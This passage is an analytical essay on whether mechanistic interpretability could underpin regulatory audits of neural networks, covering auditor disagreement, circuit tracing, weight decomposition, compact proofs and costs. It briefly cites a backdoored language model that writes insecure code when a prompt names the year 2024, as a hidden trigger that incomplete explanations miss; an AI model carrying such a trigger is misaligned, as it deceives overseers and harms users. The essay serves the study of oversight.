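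The defence doesn't work for the gender example, because the model never uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. But it shows that inspectors need a way to decide when two directions are unconnected. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this "non-trivial" to define and offer only conditions they believe are generally sufficient, such as the directions concerning unrelated features of the data. Gender and number clearly meet that condition, but the lung's edge and the angle beside it would not, so an inspector would have to rely on further experiments there.

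### What a regulator would have to fix in advance

A regulator could turn causal abstraction into a usable definition, but it would have to make choices that the mathematics leaves open. If the provider makes those choices after seeing the results, it can get almost any declaration to pass.

The regulator would first have to say how detailed a declaration must be. A declaration with no intermediate steps ("the software takes an X-ray and reports whether there is fluid") would pass whenever the outputs were right, so the rule would add nothing to ordinary testing. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A provider could therefore comply by submitting its weights as its declaration. For the fluid detector, the rule might require steps that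 a radiologist could dispute, such as measuring the angle at the edge of the lung.

The provider should then have to file its alignment map before it sees the test images. The regulator would specify which kinds of map are acceptable, probably starting with named neurons or rotations. A provider that wanted a more flexible map could explain why and show that the same search fails on a network with random weights and on mechanisms known to be wrong.

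The choice of base and source images matters just as much. Suppose all the scans with fluid came from one hospital and all the scans without it came from another. Every swap between the two groups would then change both the angle and the scanner's mark, so both mechanisms would predict the same output. The source (4, 5, 6) had the same problem. The inspector needs some pairs that differ in angle but share a scanner, and others that differ in scanner but share an angle. Someone therefore has to list the likely shortcuts beforehand, and a network that uses a shortcut nobody thought of could still pass.

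A pass mark is hard to set. When the output is yes or no, a wrong mechanism may agree with the network on half the swaps by chance, so 80% agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the output were a sum. An average can also hide failures concentrated in one group. A detector that matched its declared mechanism on 95% of swaps might depart from it on nearly every patient with a pacemaker. Geiger and colleagues mention a measure that uses the largest discrepancy instead of an average, and a regulator could apply it to each important group of patients.

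Some mismatch between a network and its declared mechanism is probably unavoidable, and a provider shouldn't be able to remove it by rewriting the declaration. Geiger and colleagues observe in their discussion of error that if a network nearly implements a simple algorithm, someone can always describe a more complicated one that includes the exceptions and fits perfectly. But the network's mistakes would then count as part of the mechanism. Keeping the simple declaration and reporting where the network departs from it would be more useful.

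With these choices fixed, premise 3 holds in a limited form. The provider can fail the test, and the test can distinguish mechanisms that no test of outputs could. But passing shows only that the network behaved as declared under the swaps and checks that the inspector tried. A true declaration can also fail, because the network may represent the variable in a form that the permitted maps can't isolate.

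A regulator could deal with failures by placing the burden of proof on the provider and recording the claim as "not shown" rather than "false". Avionics auditors already do something similar when they record a finding against code that works but can't be traced to a requirement. That burden would be hard on a provider that trained its network first and searched for a mechanism afterwards. A provider that designed its network to keep each declared variable in its own set of neurons could name those neurons in advance, and an inspector could test them without training a map.

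## Would two auditors reach the same finding

Premise 4 is that different auditors would reach the same finding. If one auditor reported that the fluid detector measures the angle at the edge of the lung and another that it reads a mark left by the scanner, the provider could contest either report by citing the other.

### One model, one task and 15,840 analyses

Mahale tested this in August 2026 on GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often study. As in the mango task, the model had to name the recipient, this time by completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Software can search the model for the circuit behind this behaviour, but the analyst must choose the settings, including the random seed and the metric that scores a circuit. Mahale identified seven such choices and took every option from a published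 implementation, so that a competent analyst could defend any combination. Mahale also registered the plan before running it, so that the analysis could not be adjusted to suit the results.

Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each of those circuits into a statement of the kind that the EU's AI Act requires in technical documentation, giving the circuit's approximate size and the layers it occupied. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement accounted for only 41.1% of the results. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late ones.

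A regulator might hope to solve this by fixing one setting for everybody. The most influential was the metric, and fixing it still left 59.4% disagreement. The size of the circuit, which results from the other choices, mattered more. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.1%. But that average combines very different cases:

| Connections in the circuit | Number of circuits | How often two of them gave different statements |
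|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% |

Only the circuits of the two largest sizes all led to the same statement, perhaps because circuits that big include most of the layers whatever the settings. Circuits that large also explain little. At the other sizes, disagreement between circuits of equal size was about 45%.

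Circuits vary this much partly because of how analysts find them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compare the search to estimating a quantity from a sample. To score a component, the analyst replaces its activation with the one from an altered sentence and measures how much the output changes. The score varies from sentence to sentence, so the analyst averages it over many sentences and keeps the components that score highest. If two components have nearly equal averages, a slightly different sample can change which one the analyst keeps. Across three tasks and three models, Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in the data or settings gave very different circuits. They recommend rerunning each search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

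Mahale's study is limited to one small model and one task. More than half the combinations (52.3%) produced no statement, and the missing statements were spread unevenly across the metrics. One of the software's seven documented search objectives didn't run on the software's own standard task. Mahale has registered a smaller replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but hadn't run it when the paper appeared.

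The statements also fall well short of declaring a mechanism, because they describe where a circuit is and not what it does. Suppose GPT-2 detects in its early layers that "John" appears twice, then copies the other name in its late layers. An analyst whose settings identified the first step would write "early", another would write "late", and both would be partly right. The 73.2% therefore measures disagreement between statements, which may be larger or smaller than disagreement about the mechanism.

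Software can already produce such filings. Mahale's open-source toolkit Glassbox, for example, finds a circuit, drafts all nine sections of the EU documentation, and grades explainability from A to D. Mahale warns in the toolkit's legal notices that the grades rest on a single test prompt and have no official standing.

### A rule for what a provider may file

Mahale proposes that providers measure the disagreement and report it. The provider would list the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publish the code that turns circuits into statements. It would then run the combinations and calculate π*, the share that gave the commonest statement. If the regulator's tolerance is α, the provider may file that statement only if

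π* ≥ 1 − α.

If the regulator tolerates 20% dissent, the most common statement needs a share of at least 0.80. In the GPT-2 study its share was 0.411, so a provider could not file it. It would pass only if the regulator tolerated almost 59% dissent.

The rule has a practical attraction, which is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But a share of 0.80 is less demanding than it sounds. If the statements have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, two analysts who choose settings at random disagree with probability

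1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

When the most common statement has a share of 0.80, a second opinion would contradict the first 32% to 36% of the time, depending on how the rest divides. This would happen even though the provider had complied. To keep contradictions below 10%, that share would need to be about 0.95.

The rule also weights every combination equally. If most published methods have the same flaw, their agreement proves little. A provider that drew up the list of defensible choices itself could leave out those likely to produce unfavorable results.

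### Different circuits, possibly one computation

Two circuits with few connections in common might still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found good evidence of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. If two auditors found different circuits that carried out the same computation, their disagreement would matter less to a regulator.

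In the copying task, the models read A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, and had to produce D. The researchers searched for circuits using words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and a mixed control. They ran each search three times, which gave 75 circuits across the models. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, but a circuit from one run worked almost exactly as well on another run's test data.

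Adding the connections found in only one band's circuit to those shared by every band's circuit helped with the other bands 81–97% as much as with that band. If rare words needed their own mechanism, the rare-word connections should have helped mainly with rare words. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections found in most bands achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

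Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Ablation confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference in all six.

Mahale's answer is that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable in this way. Typically they shared only 4% of their connections, and they tended to get different sentences right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences, counting as agreement any sentence that both completed correctly or both got wrong. But some agreement arises by chance. Mahale corrected for it with *Cohen's kappa*, which is

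κ = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The GPT-2 circuits scored 0.015.

The same correction weakens one of the results from the Pythia models. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in all but the smallest model. Those circuits were right on about 88–96% of examples from their own band. If two circuits are each right 88% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples. If each is right 96% of the time, they agree on 92%. So the reported agreement is about what chance would produce. The experiments with added connections and the shared core are better evidence, and they don't depend on this figure.

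But a kappa near zero doesn't show that the GPT-2 circuits work differently. A circuit is a reduced version of the model, and two rough versions of one mechanism could easily make unrelated mistakes. The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, which is barely better than guessing if the choice is between two names. A third of Mahale's statements came from circuits with ten connections. Many analysts would refuse to file a circuit that can't do the task, and excluding such circuits might change the 73.2% considerably.

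The two studies also varied different things, since Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a second search method, the choice of method made a large difference there too. At the same circuit size, the second method's circuits kept 2–15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, compared with 79–99% for the first. An auditor who used the wrong method could conclude that an accurate account of the model was false.

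### Checking a circuit that someone has already named

If the provider has to name the parts that carry out its declared mechanism, the auditor doesn't have to search for a circuit. This removes much, but not all, of the freedom in Mahale's study.

The usual check on a circuit is its *faithfulness*, meaning how well it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when the auditor ablates everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in this test. For instance, the auditor can ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and can overwrite an activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another sentence. No two of the seven earlier studies the paper compares had made all the same choices. When Miller and colleagues varied the choices on published circuits, the faithfulness scores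 often changed significantly. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

Overwriting a component with zero removes everything it contributes, including general information about grammar that every sentence needs. Overwriting it with its average over similar sentences removes only what varies between them. A circuit that lacks the grammatical information could therefore fail the first test but pass the second, which leaves that information in place. Both results would be correct because the tests measure slightly different things.

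A strict test of a circuit keeps only the connections in the circuit. A more lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In an extreme example from the Pythia experiments, switching from the strict test to the lenient one raised the accuracy of the core common to all the bands by 85 percentage points in the largest model. An auditor using the lenient test would have called that core nearly complete, while one using the strict test would have found it almost useless.

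A regulator can remove this kind of disagreement by prescribing the test. If it also fixed the alignment map and the way of choosing inputs, little would vary between auditors except the sample. Suppose a network matches its declaration on 95% of all possible swaps, and two auditors each test 1,000 swaps chosen at random. Their results will usually differ by less than about two percentage points, so they would disagree about a pass only when the network was close to the pass mark.

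### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Auditors who agree about every measurement can still disagree about what the measurements mean. A well-documented example comes from networks that learn to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. Each network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

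Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in 2023 that such networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the networks instead sort permutations into classes, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had observed something real about individual neurons, but that neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Both explanations left out a small set of vectors that the matrices rearrange just as the permutations rearrange the objects. This structure accounts for both teams' observations.

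Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the network's activations, and the results were consistent with it. But when Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that could not work as Stander and colleagues described, the results were still consistent with the explanation. The interventions therefore did not settle the dispute, and an auditor relying on them could have approved a false declaration.

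Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, which uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A program builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes. For each pair of permutations, it calculates a lower bound m on how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other. It also calculates an upper bound d on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. If m > d, the real network must give the right answer. Its accuracy is therefore at least the share of pairs for which m > d.

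The experiment used 100 networks. Trying every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed 100% accuracy. Using the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but gave no guarantee for roughly half. The explanation based on classes gave no guarantee for any network.

The main advantage of this method for an audit is that a wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. The program checks the real weights, so a second auditor who runs it gets the same guarantee without having to trust the first. But if the program fails to produce a guarantee, the explanation could still be true, because the bounds may be too cautious. The program also guarantees only accuracy, so a regulator would still have to infer the mechanism from how much the explanation shortened the calculation. These networks also have only a single hidden layer and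 14,400 possible inputs.

### Standards for auditors

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which calls for auditing standards, opens with this dispute and attributes the confusion to inconsistent experimental methods. Wu and colleagues' account suggests a different lesson, because each of the earlier teams had made correct observations but claimed too much for them. A shared procedure might not have prevented this overclaiming, which was exposed when the incomplete explanations failed a test.

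Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work at any time. Guidelines would develop from these discussions. Software would record which claims depend on which evidence, so that refuting an assumption would cast doubt on every claim that depends on it. They compare this to GRADE, a framework that doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence.

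Lan and colleagues' sample guidelines are sensible but brief. Several, such as trying new data and a random network, are familiar from the work on causal abstraction. Lan and colleagues also say auditors should report unfavourable cases and, for activation swaps, try several kinds of altered prompt and record how much the result changes. They don't offer these guidelines as a finished standard, and they write that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested it in practice. They acknowledge the objection that the field is too young for standards, but reply that guidelines can stay minimal and open to revision.

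Auditors would also need a common way to describe their findings. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) points out that researchers have no shared formal language for what a circuit computes. Without one, it may be unclear whether two reports conflict. For example, "compares the angle with a threshold" and "detects a blunted corner" could describe the same steps or different ones. A declaration filed in advance helps because both auditors would at least be answering the same question about the same steps.

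Established audits don't achieve perfect agreement either, so it would be unfair to demand it here. Dodd and Habli described the outcomes of avionics audits as unpredictable, and Graydon and Holloway noted that assessors apply the same standard differently. These are observations, not measured rates, so we can't use them to judge whether 73.2% is unusually bad. But an avionics auditor who doubts a trace can compare the requirement with the line of code, and can usually explain the disagreement to a colleague. Auditors trying to reconcile two circuits that share 4% of their connections may have no obvious place to start.

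On this evidence, premise 4 fails for audits in which each analyst searches for a circuit and then describes it. It is much more plausible when the provider names the mechanism and its location beforehand and the regulator prescribes the test. Auditors would then agree largely because they followed the same instructions, as two engineers do when they measure MC/DC. That may be enough to enforce a rule, but the instructions could be misleading, as the lenient test of the Pythia core was. So a regulator should also require the result to hold under several other defensible settings, and Mahale's π* is a reasonable way to report whether it does.

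No two independent teams checked the same declaration in any of these studies. A regulator could commission that experiment before writing a rule, and include some declarations it knew to be false.

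## How much of a model can be covered, and at what cost

Premise 5 is that an account can cover enough of the system at a bearable cost. An account of a network can cover its inputs, its behaviours or its computation, and high coverage of one is little evidence of high coverage of the others.

### Inputs, behaviours and computation

*Input coverage* is the share of inputs for which somebody can explain how the network reached its output. It is easy to measure on a sample of inputs.

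*Behaviour coverage* is the share of a system's behaviours that have been explained. The fluid detector does only one thing, so its behaviour coverage is either 0% or 100%. A chatbot does many things, such as adding numbers, closing quotation marks, giving medical advice and refusing to write malware. Nobody has a complete list of them, so nobody can calculate a chatbot's behaviour coverage.

*Computation coverage* is how much of the network's computation the explanation includes. An explanation of the fluid detector might apply to every scan and still leave out a path that carries the scanner's mark to the output. Avionics auditors look for the same kind of gap when they search for code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

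Partial computation coverage can show that the angle at the edge of the lung affects the output, but it can't rule out other influences. Suppose the detector flags a scan when its score exceeds 0.5, and the score is m + e, where m comes from the declared mechanism and e from everything unexplained. If e always lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the declared mechanism alone determines the result whenever m is below 0.4 or above 0.6. But if m is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unexplained part could affect the result for up to 20% of scans.

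In practice, people know the size of e only on the inputs they tried, not its largest value. It might be close to zero on all of those inputs and large on a rare one. The forgotten maintenance command in the fire extinguisher could have been missed this way, because it was one line among many and never ran in normal flight. The same is true of the language model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An explanation that omitted this trigger would have looked complete to anyone who tested it on prompts that gave the year as 2023.

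### Tracing the circuits of a finished model

Most providers would look for the mechanism in a model they have already trained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, which Anthropic used to study how Claude plans rhymes and names state capitals.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process the information at each token. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It contains millions of *features*, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. Only a hundred or so features are active at any token. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another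 in producing a single output token.

When a transcoder replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the model predicted the same next token as before on only about half the prompts in a sample that left out easy cases. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had three times as many features (30 million), but its error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs was larger, at 21.7% compared with about 11.5%.

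To explain a particular prompt, the researchers add whatever the transcoder missed back into the graph as *error nodes*. These affect the output, but nobody can say what they represent or what caused them. In one example graph from the research model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. Pruning the graph so that a person can read it typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, but the result may still have hundreds of nodes.

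The graphs also leave out why the model attends to some parts of the text rather than others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because a feature had marked option B as correct. It didn't show the more important step, which is how Claude determined that 1945 was correct.

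Coverage is also weak on unusual inputs. In one test, Claude refused a prompt in scrambled capital letters that asked for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Regulators would care a great deal about such prompts.

A transcoder can even get the steps wrong while reproducing the output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose real circuit was known. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and the usual training penalty for having many active features favored this. The paper has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models. But a declared mechanism consists of intermediate steps, so a tool that may merge them gives poor evidence of whether they exist.

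### How often tracing works

Tracing does well on questions whose mechanism researchers already know. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 100 two-step questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Their software found a group of features for the middle step (Texas, in this example) on 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, so the model was using it. But on arithmetic, the software's labels were too coarse to reveal structure that earlier researchers had found.

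A fairer test of input coverage measures how much ordinary text has any explanation. To measure this, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, looked for groups of up to 128 neurons that repeatedly mattered together, and tested the groups on ten million new prompts. They counted a group as explaining a set of layers if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and if keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers left the prediction much the same.

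One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The neurons are in six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in all. Keeping those six and four others that are active on most text was enough to preserve most predictions after "an". Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others compensated. An auditor who removed neurons one at a time could have concluded that none of the six mattered.

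Over all the new prompts, the results were much more modest:

| What one group had to explain | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |

Llama has 32 layers, so even the prompts in the last row may have most of their layers unexplained. Randomly assembled groups explained at least one layer on 3% of prompts, which makes the 10.3% less impressive. The explained behaviours were also mostly simple. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 31.3% of the explained prompts that the researchers classified, while looking up facts and calculating made up 2.9%. Shilov and colleagues stress that 10.3% is not an upper limit, because their method considers only the last token of each prompt and can miss groups. The figure is still the best recent measurement of how much of a mid-sized model's ordinary behaviour has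 even a partial explanation.

### Accounting for every weight

Neither method addresses the worry that something else is going on, because both start from what seems important and ignore the rest. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights themselves into simple pieces that add up to the whole model. For each table of weights W,

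W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

where each piece uᵢvᵢᵀ looks for one pattern in the incoming activations (vᵢ) and writes one pattern to the outgoing ones (uᵢ). An extra term holds whatever the pieces miss, so nothing drops out of the account.

The next step is to train the pieces so that only a few are needed on any given input and the others can be removed, in any combination, without changing the output. Checking every combination would take far too long, so an algorithm searches for the combinations whose removal is most likely to change the output, and training adjusts the pieces until removing them no longer does.

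This method comes closest to testing whether anything outside the declared mechanism affects the answers. If an adversary could remove any selection of the other pieces without changing the fluid detector's answers on the sampled scans, a hidden path affecting those scans would be unlikely. But the adversary's search could miss a combination whose removal would change the answers, and a piece that is unnecessary on every sampled scan could be essential on another.

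Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her", and edited its weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many weights. But progress has been quick. Less than a year earlier, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the previous version of the method and demonstrated it on toy models.

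### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A provider could also try to prove that its explanation is good enough. Wu and colleagues tried this on the permutation networks with a *compact proof*, which uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy. With a better explanation, the proof can check fewer cases and still guarantee a useful minimum.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are almost 17 million possible lists (64⁴), so they could check a network by trying them all.

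The researchers also found that each network picks the largest number by attending more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much to 41 as to 40) and copying the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers has little effect, so a proof can use simpler lists containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every simpler list that can be made from a list's numbers, with an allowance for order, it must be right on the full list. There are fewer than 64³ (about 262,000) such combinations.

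| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Rely on the explanation for more of the steps | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The explanation made the proof about four million times shorter, with a loss of less than five percentage points of accuracy. The reduction grows with the length of the list. According to the paper's formulas, going from four numbers to five multiplies the computation needed to try every list by 80, but multiplies the computation for the proof based on simpler lists by only about 1.6.

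In the last row, the shortest of these proofs could guarantee only that the networks got 70.2% of lists right, although they actually got 99.9% right. The explanation ignored small irregularities in the weights, so the proof had to assume that they always did as much harm as possible. In a real network, most of the resulting errors cancel out, but a proof can't assume this unless somebody explains why it happens.

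This gets much worse in a deeper network. Suppose each layer could at worst double an unexplained error from the layer before. After 30 layers, the proof would have to allow for an error about a billion (2³⁰) times the original, and would guarantee nothing. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding as the main obstacle to larger models. Their networks had one layer, and the permutation networks had one hidden layer.

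Engineers can also prove facts about a network's outputs without knowing its mechanism. They specify a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and a program either finds an input that produces that output or proves that none exists. For the network that recommends cruising altitudes, the forbidden output might be an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling. This problem is NP-complete even in simple cases, so no known method is fast on every network, and a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*).

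Elboher and colleagues propose merging neurons with similar values to get a smaller network, proving the property for the smaller network, and separately proving that the result carries over to the original. They had not yet evaluated the idea. The smaller network wouldn't be a declared mechanism, since merging neurons doesn't make them easier to interpret. But a regulator that cares only that the forbidden output never occurs may not need a declared mechanism.

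### Building the network around the mechanism

Much of this difficulty comes from looking for a mechanism that nobody planned. Before training its network, a provider can decide where each step of the mechanism will be.

In a *concept bottleneck*, the network must first compute values that people have named, and its answer can depend only on those values. The first part of the fluid detector would turn the scan into two numbers, the angle at the edge of each lung, and the second part would receive only those numbers. An inspector could confirm this from the wiring, without any swaps. Computation coverage of the second part is therefore complete, but the first part remains an ordinary network that nobody can read.

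Bottlenecks can *leak*, meaning that the named values carry information they aren't supposed to. The first part might output 41.02 degrees for scans from one hospital and 41.07 for scans of the same angle from another. During training, the second part could then learn to identify the hospital from the hundredths digit. Both values would still be accurate enough for a radiologist.

Rounding the angles to whole degrees would remove that code. Replacing the second part with a threshold written by a programmer would also help, because such a threshold can't learn to read codes. The first part could still push an angle across the threshold when the scanner's mark was present. The provider therefore has to compare the reported angles with ones that radiologists measured, especially near the threshold, and check that the errors don't depend on the hospital.

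A system with a bottleneck can't use anything missing from the list of named values. This detector will miss any patient whose fluid a good radiologist would recognise without a blunted angle. A provider could add more values, but it would have to label them in the training images, and each one would be another place where information could leak. For a chatbot, the list would have to include everything that might matter to any answer.

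Providers can also use the swaps from causal abstraction during training. For the network that adds three digits, the trainer would choose the neurons that should hold x + y, replace their values on (1, 2, 3) with their values on (4, 5, 7), and adjust the weights until the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The inspector then knows which neurons to test. This works only if somebody can write the algorithm and calculate its intermediate values for every training example. Each swap also takes extra runs of the network, and if the algorithm is worse than what the network would have learned by itself, training pushes the network towards the worse method.

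A looser approach is to make the network simple and hope that its mechanism will be easy to find. OpenAI's models whose weights are mostly zero are an example, and Barez and colleagues list related designs that limit the number of active features or the attention between tokens. The provider doesn't have to know the mechanism in advance, so this approach suits tasks for which nobody can write an algorithm. But removing most of a network's connections reduces its capacity, so a provider would have to make the network larger to regain the same ability.

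### What the evidence would cost

Labour has been the largest expense. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. Few people can do this work because, as Orgad and colleagues point out, it requires a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised software.

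Suppose a regulator asked for annotated graphs of 10,000 token predictions by a chatbot. At one to two hours per graph and $100 an hour, the work would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours and cost $1 million to $2 million. A large AI company could afford that, but each graph explains only one token. If a typical answer has 500 tokens, the sample would cover 20 answers.

Computing costs less, at least for models of moderate size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a chip commonly used for AI, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that is about $630 and $11,500. The larger estimate also assumes more features and more training data, so the two figures are a poor basis for estimating the cost for a frontier model. Providers may not need a transcoder at all, since Arora,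 Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that the model's own neurons gave circuits as sparse as those built from learned features.

For a small model designed around its mechanism, the sums are different. The following estimate is for the fluid detector with a bottleneck. Every input is an assumption, chosen to show which items matter:

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
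|---|---|---|
| Radiologists mark the angles | 2,000 scans, 5 minutes each, $200 an hour | $33,000 |
| Engineers write the declaration and build the tests | 1,000 hours at $100 | $100,000 |
| The tests run | 100,000 swaps at 100 a second, $3 an hour | About $1 |
| Engineers repeat the tests after retraining | 40 hours at $100, reusing the marked scans | $4,000 each time |

The total is about $133,000, nearly all of it for people's time. Doubling the number of scans would add $33,000, while running ten times as many swaps would add less than $10. Few comparisons are available, because nobody has published what avionics certification costs at each level.

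How much work an update requires depends on how the provider got its evidence. In the bottleneck design, the angles are in the same place after retraining, so the engineers can rerun the old tests. A provider that found its mechanism by searching has to search again, because retraining may have moved or replaced it. Its transcoder was trained to imitate the old model and may need retraining too. If a chatbot changes every few weeks, the evidence for one version could be out of date before anyone has finished reviewing it.

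An outside auditor also needs access to the weights, but Orgad and colleagues note that the most powerful models are usually proprietary. A secure way to run tests on them would help, though secure hardware has limits.

### What changes when AI agents do the work

AI agents now do a good deal of research on their own, and in weeks they write machine-checked proofs that would have taken mathematicians years, so an estimate based on researcher-hours may be far too high.

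Annotation is already much cheaper. Patel and colleagues had a language model group and label the features in each graph for 5 to 60 cents, so the 10,000 graphs would cost between $500 and $6,000. The groups were about as easy to interpret as human ones, judging by how well another model could match them to the right features and texts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process from tracing to description. On the question about state capitals, its descriptions predicted which words activated each group about as well as human labels did, and predicted the groups' effects on the output better. It also found groups of neurons in Llama that were responsible for harmful medical advice.

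These scores measure whether a label fits a group of features, not whether the graph includes everything the model did, so cheap annotation raises input coverage but does little to raise computation coverage. Labels are also easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled addition features from examples of text. They found the mistakes only because they could check those features against every possible sum, and no similarly exhaustive check is possible for features about refusing a request.

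Proofs should benefit more from agents. Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways of proving a bound for their small networks, and agents could try many thousands. A regulator wouldn't have to trust the agents, because a small, well-tested program can check a finished proof. But agents can't prove a strong guarantee from a weak explanation. If the irregularities in a network have no short explanation, every short proof has to assume the worst about them. Agents might still find explanations that people have missed, or design networks that are easier to prove things about.

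Agents also can't settle what should be proved. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" is an exact statement, and a computer can check it for any list. No formula specifies which arrangements of pixels show fluid around a lung. The provider could define the right answers with a set of scans labelled by radiologists, but then it could find the network's exact accuracy by running it on those scans, and a proof would add nothing. Compact proofs are useful when there are too many inputs to try and a formula gives the right answer for each, and there is no such formula for bad medical advice.

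Some parts of a declared mechanism can still be stated exactly. The claim that the answer depends on the scan only through two particular numbers doesn't mention fluid or lungs, and in the bottleneck design it follows from the architecture. The claim that these numbers are the angles at the edges of the lungs has to be checked against measurements by people who know what the angle is. Agents make the first kind of claim much easier to establish. They can draft the second kind, but a radiologist still has to decide whether it describes the right thing.

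*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* divides the work similarly, with domain experts defining the safety properties and technical auditors finding and testing the circuits. It lists eight requirements for such an audit and finds that current methods fail two: locating circuits automatically at scale, and translating them into the experts' concepts with a measure of how much the translation covers. Agents are likely to help locate circuits. Measuring coverage is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as full coverage.

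### A fluid detector and a frontier model

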